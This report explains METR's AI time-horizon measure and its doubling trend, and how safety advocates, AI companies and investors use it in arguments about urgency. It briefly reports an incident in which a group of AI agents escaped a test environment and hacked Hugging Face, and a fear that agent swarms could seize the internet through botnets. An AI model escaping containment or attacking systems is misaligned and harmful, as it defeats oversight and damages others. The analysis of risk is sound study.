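# The AI Time-Horizon Trend as an Argument for Urgency

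## What the time horizon measures and where the seven-month figure comes from

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and used it to report that the horizon of the best AI systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Safety advocates, AI companies and government bodies have since cited the trend, often to argue that little time remains to prepare for AI systems that could do serious harm. Critics doubt that the trend supports that conclusion, and METR's researchers share some of the doubts.

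METR is small for the attention its chart gets. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to set it up in 2023, about 30 people work there, and most of its money comes from private philanthropies. AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in return for help testing their models.

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Models soon solve nearly all the questions, which researchers call saturation. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the tests don't provide a continuous record of progress. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, no single benchmark has questions easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet.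 GPT-2 is OpenAI's language model from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Anthropic's from early 2025. The time horizon uses human time as a common scale, so a problem that takes a person an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, whichever test each came from.

### From timed tasks to a single number

METR uses a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* times). One very slow attempt distorts this less than it would an ordinary average.

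AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Each agent makes several attempts at each task, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

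Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve for each agent gives values for β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

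An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose an agent attempts four groups of tasks, with these results:

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 67% | 2 |
| 80 minutes | 33% | 0.5 |
| 160 minutes | 20% | 0.25 |

Each time the task length doubles, the number of successes per failure halves, which corresponds to β = 1 with natural logarithms. The ratio falls to one success per failure at 40 minutes, so the agent's 50% horizon is 40 minutes, even though nobody gave it a 40-minute task. Putting *h* = 40 and *t* = 10 into the formula gives σ(log 4) = 80%, as in the table, so the agent's 80% horizon is ten minutes. Real results are noisier, so the fit uses the values of *h* and β whose curve comes closest to them.

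To get a trend, METR repeats this for each leading model and plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If a successor to the invented agent came out 14 months later with a horizon of 160 minutes, the horizon would have doubled twice, or once every seven months.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the unit is hours, many readers mistakenly take a five-hour horizon to mean that a system can work unattended for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent could therefore finish a two-hour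 task in much less than two hours, while another could run all night on something a person would do in twenty minutes. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original study, describes the horizon better in a January 2026 note for METR on the measure's limits, as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

The word "serial" affects what counts as one task. A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

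How long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for an AI only on average, so a model may reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times set the scale also start each task without prior context. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would need less.

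### The March 2025 study

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), were new and between one and 30 seconds long. The paper includes them because models from before 2023 fail at almost anything longer, and a trend back to 2019 requires some tasks that those models can do.

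A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of about nine minutes is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that simulates trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. The researchers judged that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour.

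Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average did the longer tasks. METR employees did the short ones, timing themselves with a web tool built to record seconds accurately. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the researchers used only those to set task lengths. They reasoned that many failures had causes that would not apply to an AI: a participant lacked the expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to the next task. They acknowledge that dropping the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what the models can do. For 21 HCAST tasks they had no usable timing and relied on their own estimates.

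The first version of the study covered 11 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, with about eight runs of each model on each task. Tasks with graded scores had a pass mark set at human level. On RE-Bench, for instance, an agent had to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Averaged over all the models, success fell steadily as the logarithm of the time people needed for a task rose, and human time explained about 80% of the variation. The whole method depends on this relationship, which is fairly strong, though tasks of equal length still differ a good deal in how hard they are for a model.

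GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for later models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first "reasoning" model) in December 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, reached about one hour. It solved some tasks that take experts several hours, but METR found it reliable only on tasks that take them a few minutes.

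A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, or roughly five and a half to eight months. After adding o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, Kwa and colleagues revised the figure to 207 days (166 to 240). In January, METR (2026) recomputed the series with a new task set, keeping the old estimates for the earliest models, and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. All three estimates are close to seven months. Kwa and colleagues presented the study in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

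To get the interval, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of their data, varying which task families, tasks and runs were included, and recalculated the doubling time for each. They trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for AI shifts every model's estimate in the same direction, which hardly changes the slope. METR also tested linear and hyperbolic growth, but both fitted the data worse than steady doubling.

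### The projection to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues then asked when the trend would reach a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the same task would exceed human performance at things like writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. A month is also about when new employees finish onboarding and start producing value for their employer, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

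*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and uses a doubling time of 218 days. Going from 39 minutes to 167 hours is an increase of about 257 times, or eight doublings. That would take about 4.8 years from o1's release, reaching 167 hours in late 2029. With the uncertainty in the data included, the paper gives an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

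Disputes over whether a given model has a one-hour horizon matter much less to the forecast than disputes over the doubling time. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date for a month-long horizon would move back by one doubling, about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would move back by 4.8 years. Even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift it by just over three doublings, about two years.

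METR already had some doubt about the rate when it announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. It warned of "substantial model error" and noted that a trend line fitted only to the 2024 and 2025 models would predict month-long tasks about two and a half years sooner. METR had less confidence in that line because only six models in the first version of the study were from those two years.

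The forecast by Kwa and colleagues assumes that the trend continues and that progress on their tasks carries over to real ones. Their interval does not account for uncertainty about either assumption, and they say that these two questions are the source of most of their uncertainty. Their tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize a single mistake, so progress may not show up at the same speed in ordinary work. They thought that training models specifically to act as agents would probably speed up the trend, although the gains of 2024 and 2025 might turn out to be a one-time boost. Limits on computing power could slow the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. The researchers expected substantial automation of that research once horizons reach tens of hours.

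*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* also points out that a system able to do everything expert humans can, however long the task, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling.

The forecast concerns software and research tasks, and the researchers distinguished it from Ngo's broader idea of a system that can do any month-long job. According to Second Thoughts, many readers wrongly took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers, or most remote workers, would arrive within five years, though it offered little evidence about such AI beyond some against the most aggressive forecasts. In a January 2026 retrospective for METR, Kwa still stood by the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months and the projection of one-month tasks around 2030. He called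 both more important than the exact horizon of any one model.

In the paper's first version, the researchers wrote that a system capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, intuitively seemed transformative for society and might have abilities that could threaten it with catastrophic harm. Later estimates of the trend are faster. According to METR, horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, while a seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of about two and a half.

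## The argument for urgency that safety advocates build on the trend

Soon after METR published the trend, people who work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI began citing it as a reason to hurry. They disagree about dates and tone, but most of their arguments go through the same steps:

1. The length of the tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, and since 2024 it has grown faster than before.
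2. This growth will probably continue for at least a few more years.
3. Once AI can complete tasks that take people weeks or months, it could do much of the work of AI research and so speed up its own development. It could also cause serious harm without a person directing it.
4. Safeguards, laws and institutions take years to build.
5. Work on them must therefore start now, before such AI exists.

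METR's chart is direct evidence for the first step. Advocates need other evidence for the rest.

### Where the other premises come from

A fitted line can't show that growth will continue, so advocates look at what causes it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes the fullest case. Benjamin Todd published it in March 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and updated it in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd argues that more computing power and better algorithms drive progress, and that both can keep growing until at least 2028, since companies are on track to triple the computing power available for training each year. After that, he expects growth to become harder, because another hundredfold increase in computing power would cost trillions of dollars and AI chips already use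 around half of the most advanced chip-making capacity. He concludes that by about 2030 AI will either sustain its own progress or slow down. If he is right, there is good reason to expect the trend to continue for about two more years, which is long enough for the argument at the faster rates but not at the slower one.

The claim about AI research depends on a theory of feedback. If AI systems could replace the programmers at an AI company, the company would build better systems sooner, and those would speed up the work again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would start in earnest with AI that codes better than the best humans. The group's *Beyond The Last Horizon* admits that nobody really knows what time horizon such a system would have, and says that people who guess usually say months. Eli Lifland, the group's in-house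 forecaster, was so unsure that METR's tasks resemble real work that the 80th percentile of his estimate of the horizon was 1,200 years.

METR's researchers have become more careful about predicting the effects of long time horizons. Kwa and colleagues originally wrote that a system capable of month-long tasks intuitively seems transformative, but in the revised version of their paper they write only that they "cannot rule out" that it could be. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its test tasks are self-contained while most months-long human work requires collaboration.

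Shorter horizons might also be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can split a month-long project into parts, but five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. She says it might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, but that it isn't clear how far it will go.

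Some evidence from late 2026 also suggests that AI can speed up AI research before it reaches month-long horizons. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed most of the gain to Anthropic's use of AI in research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had included a guess that doubling research speed would take horizons of about six months. But Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. The gain is therefore evidence for the feedback loop, but it provides little evidence about what a long horizon adds.

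On serious harm, Todd cites the 2026 incident in which a large group of AI agents worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had a month-long horizon at the time.

The chart is not evidence that laws and safeguards are slow to develop. Todd's statement that "as a society, we're not ready" is a judgment about institutions. METR's own work is a small example of the problem. In May 2026 it was already developing longer tasks because the best models had outgrown the old ones, but it did not publish results from a new set until November. If horizons double every four months, they nearly triple in half a year.

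Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, made a version of the argument that needs less certainty. 80,000 Hours interviewed her in February 2025, a month before the paper came out, for an episode titled "Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now". She said it would not be surprising if AI could improve itself autonomously within two years, and that people should ask whether they are confident this won't happen, rather than whether they are confident it will. Because the result could be catastrophic, she thought even a one percent chance deserved attention. By that standard, the trend only has to be plausible, although this leaves open which precautions are justified.

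### How the choice of rate changes the message

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. To reach one working month (167 hours), the target Kwa and colleagues chose, the horizon has to grow 170-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. When it gets there depends on how long each doubling takes. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that safeguards take three years to build.

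| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for 7.4 doublings | Month-long horizon | Latest start for three-year safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 52 months | mid-2029 | mid-2026 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 30 months | August 2027 | August 2024 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 27 months | May 2027 | May 2024 |

METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time is seven months, and Todd and many others use four months, the rate since 2024. The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports the figure from The Information, a technology news site.

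METR's fitted line reaches a one-month time horizon in about 2030. A projection that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets there sooner because that model was already above the line. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues moved their central estimate to mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that if progress followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, month-long horizons would probably arrive by 2027.

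In March 2025, someone who believed the seven-month rate and the three-year estimate still had more than a year before work had to begin, while someone who believed the four-month rate was already late. The time left also affects which measures make sense. Training researchers, drafting laws and building institutions are sensible with several years left, but with only two, most of that would come too late and the remaining option is to slow AI development. Todd's article asks readers to change careers, which suits the longer schedule, although his own extrapolation uses the faster rate. Mowshowitz, writing in November 2026, raises the possibility of stopping the AI companies.

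The rate also determines how long a government would have before AI reached a year-long horizon if it waited to act until the first clear case of a month-long one. Going from a month to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 3.6 doublings, or just over two years at the seven-month rate and about 14 months at the four-month rate.

*METR Time Horizons* shows that a temporary speedup can shorten the schedule too. The author expected growth to slow from one doubling every 3.5 months back to one every seven months in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But two years at the faster rate would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, equal to roughly two extra years of progress. Even with the slowdown, the author's median estimate for AGI was three years away.

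Forecasters who picked a middle rate have so far been too cautious. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumed a doubling time of about 170 days, which put two-week horizons around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives about 11 hours by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and according to Faisal, METR's November update puts models like it at about a work week. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because METR used a new task set for the later figure.

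### AI 2027 and 80,000 Hours

The best-known use of the trend is in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research over the following years and what could go wrong. AI 2027's supporting paper, *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The first of the paper's two methods extends METR's trend and adjusts for a possible change of pace.

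One of the scenario's writers later said that the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published the chart. The chart gave readers a public reason to believe a date the team had reached by other means. *Beyond The Last Horizon* acknowledges the criticism that its writers rely too heavily on straight lines, and answers that a straight line is "a great place for a forecast to start".

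Safety advocates also explain why the trend might accelerate. People finish long projects by breaking them into stages, keeping track of those stages and learning new skills on the way. An AI that picked up these general skills might go from year-long tasks to much longer ones more easily than it went from seconds to a day. This gave the AI Futures Project a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. If horizons instead kept doubling every seven months, the group's reading of METR's 80% chart gives day-long horizons in 2028, year-long ones around 2035 and lifetime-long ones around 2040, a much less alarming schedule.

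The name AI 2027 makes the forecast sound more definite than it was. The group's forecasts had 2027 as the single most likely year, but most of the medians were later. Lifland's median was December 2028, a contributing METR researcher's was October 2027, and the average for three forecasters at the company FutureSearch was January 2032. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wrote a scenario because it "feels more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument.

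At 80,000 Hours, Todd calls METR's graph "likely the world's most important benchmark". His October 2026 version starts from the horizon at 80% success, which he puts at three hours. Extending the growth rate since 2024 gives month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. The 2028 date is consistent with a doubling time of four months, since going from three hours to 167 takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months. Using the stricter success rate makes the date about a year later than the 50% horizon would give at the same speed. Todd thinks a model that could do METR's month-long tasks might be nearly as productive as a human machine-learning engineer, and that a company could run millions of copies of it.

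His colleague Rob Wiblin has since qualified his own use of the chart. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin said that people often cite it as strong evidence that AI will soon take over AI research, "including me in past episodes". He now stresses that coding is only one part of that research, and a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do as AI takes it over. Some of their other work is messy and takes a long time, and AI could lag on it by many years. He still ended the episode by calling for limits on dangerous research practices.

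### The chart on social media

Campaign accounts dropped most of the qualifications. In July 2025, METR posted rough estimates of time horizons on nine other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, video understanding and self-driving. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, and horizons on different benchmarks differed by a factor of more than 100. METR added that on some tests, the time humans needed was a poor guide to difficulty for models. For example, questions about long videos were not much harder for models than questions about short ones.

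An account called AISafetyMemes shared this as an "Incredible chart", wrote that progress was "SPEEDING UP, not slowing down", and recommended the chart for anyone who suffers from "Exponential Slope Blindness". David Orban, who had just published a paper arguing that AI progress was accelerating, reposted it and said that METR's doubling time had dropped from seven months to four. METR had not reported that drop. Seven months was the trend on METR's own tasks, and four months was the median across the nine other benchmarks. METR did say in the same thread that newer models such as o3 suggested a doubling time shorter than seven months, so the accounts were right about the direction.

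### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's forecasts are an unusually clear record of a safety advocate checking her predictions against the trend. As of January 14, 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent rate might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

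Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5 Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and that she would now guess a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she also drew on other evidence. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though these had unusually precise specifications.

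The November figure of about 40 hours, a work week, is well above her January median and at the top of the range she gave then, but still far below her March guess, with a few weeks of the year left. After one surprising model, she raised her forecast by more than the data have so far justified. Her March forecast now looks too high by a larger factor than her January forecast was too low.

### May 2026: the Mythos point

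In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the reaction on Twitter was "panic". One user joked that the horizon would soon be 580 times the age of the universe. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Marcus calls usually sober, worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, so that nobody could measure the limits of AI any longer.

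METR had made a similar point. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's time horizon, and a task set in which only five of 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR called measurements in that range too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolations. Wildeford's worry about measurement was therefore reasonable, while people who posted extrapolations from the new point ignored METR's warning. Marcus also thought the worry was misplaced, because the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure models at an 80% or 95% success rate.

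Some forecasters tried to get around the limit. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and converted Mythos's jump on it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, or more than two work weeks, a result the author called "completely insane". The figure is outside METR's interval and about twice what METR later measured with longer tasks for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

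### Why advocates rely on this chart

Advocates keep returning to the chart mainly because they have few alternatives. An argument about how much time is left needs a quantity that grows predictably and is comparable across years. Ordinary benchmarks saturate. Computing power grows steadily, but it measures what goes into AI rather than what AI can do. The Epoch index covers many years, but its points mean nothing to someone outside the field. Expert forecasts vary widely, and Todd writes that there are only different groups of experts with different drawbacks, so he prefers to look at trends and what drives them. The time horizon covers the years since 2019, is expressed in minutes and hours, and grows regularly enough for a reader to extend the line with a ruler.

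The trend also persuades people. When a reader asked what his article was for, Todd answered that, in his experience, people are most likely to take AI risk seriously if they believe powerful AI might come soon. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, calls the chart "one of the clearest ways to communicate" exponential progress in AI, but argues that it misleads people about real work.

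By then some advocates had moved on to other evidence. Mowshowitz based his warning that month that "We are running out of time" on METR's investigation of Anthropic, not on time horizons. He quoted Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, so a chart of public models lags behind. He also quoted Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. This evidence bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. By contrast, METR publishes the raw data and analysis code for its time horizons.

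## How AI companies have used the trend

AI companies cite rising time horizons both as a reason for caution and as evidence that their models are improving. Anthropic has done both in a single paragraph. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures for how long their agents run, which readers easily mistake for time horizons. Investors watch METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing.

### "When AI builds itself"

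On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic planned to raise the subject with lawmakers in the following months. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, called the essay "arguably the most important development" of a period in which the US government also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models.

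Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, begins its evidence with METR's trend. Favaro and Clark write that the length of the tasks AI can "reliably complete" has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Their three examples are all Anthropic models. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The examples include no OpenAI models, though several set records on METR's chart in those two years, so a warning about the whole industry also serves as a record of Claude's improvement.

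Favaro and Clark's figures are slightly imprecise. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 3.7's time horizon at about one hour, not an hour and a half. Going from four minutes to 12 hours in two years takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months, which is faster than the rate they state. But two endpoints give only a crude estimate of a trend, and "roughly every four months" is close to what other people calculated at the time.

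If the trend held, they wrote, in 2026 AI could do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. A time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubles every four months would reach 40 hours in September 2026, a working month in May 2027 and more than 500 hours by the end of that year. The forecast for 2026 has held up so far, since METR's November estimate was about a work week.

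"Reliably" is too strong for this evidence. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that the figures are for 50% success and that the trend line looks the same at 80%. Even so, the 80% horizon would reach week-long tasks later.

Most of the essay is about work inside Anthropic, because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower.

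One of Anthropic's tests concerns research judgment, the part of the work that AI does worst. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

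Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could level off, AI could do most of the work of AI development while people set its direction, or AI could build its successors without people. They think the evidence points to the second, and they call the first unlikely because progress has not yet slowed in any capability they measure.

Favaro and Clark asked for the option of a pause, not an immediate one, and said that Anthropic would expect to slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification is the hard part. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. Governments have built verification systems before, for example for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they took decades. "We don't have that long," Favaro and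 Clark write. The trend matters most to their argument here, because if AI can do week-long tasks in 2027, work on verification has to start now, whatever one thinks of a pause. They leave open what should trigger a pause and who should decide when it ends.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Three months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, neither of which is the time-horizon trend.

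Amodei's first reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He links to accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic, including the June essay, so METR's trend supports his claim only indirectly. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't calculate this from any trend.

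Amodei also argues that a slowdown makes sense now, though it didn't in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about how dangerous AI behaves, but they can learn a great deal from current models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument doesn't depend on how fast horizons are growing, but the growth rate does affect how much progress he is asking to delay. At one doubling every four months, horizons would grow 64-fold in two years.

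Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, such as METR, who would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

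### How long an agent runs

AI companies often report how long their agents work without help, but nobody can work out a model's time horizon from a claim that it "worked for 30 hours". Such a claim gives the length of the run but leaves out how long a skilled person would have needed, whether the result was any good, and how often similar runs fail.

Two cases from the June essay show how much the time Claude spends on a task, which is not a time horizon, can differ from the time people take. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the cause in about two hours, and the company estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. In an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours and closed 97% of the performance gap that the experiment measured. Two researchers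 had spent about a week on the same problem and closed 23%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic explained that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's tests involve no interaction with people and no real consequences, and the five hours are the time a human would need for the tasks.

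Anthropic nevertheless concluded that people give AI less freedom than it can handle. The gap between five hours and 45 minutes is weak evidence for that, since an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The steady growth of the longest run times is better evidence. They did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had. For the same reason, run times can't confirm METR's trend. The newsletter Latent Space called the two "directionally similar", but run times also grow when users attempt bigger projects and shrink when models get faster.

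Four months later, Favaro and Clark blurred the distinction in *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that METR found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR had estimated the difficulty of the tasks the model could do, not how long it could work.

OpenAI describes tasks by how long they would take a human in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI speeds up its research. It announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This resembles a time horizon without a success rate. OpenAI did not cite METR's trend, but it sorted its researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would need and labeled the groups "time horizon".

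In the same report, OpenAI counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor in its research organization. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. By October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Time horizons grew far more slowly over those five months, even by the fastest estimates.

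### Investors and METR's independence

The journalist Kevin Roose visited METR's office in April 2026 for an article carried by The Indian Express. He reported that Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or accelerating, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's scores. He wrote that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory", and that it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

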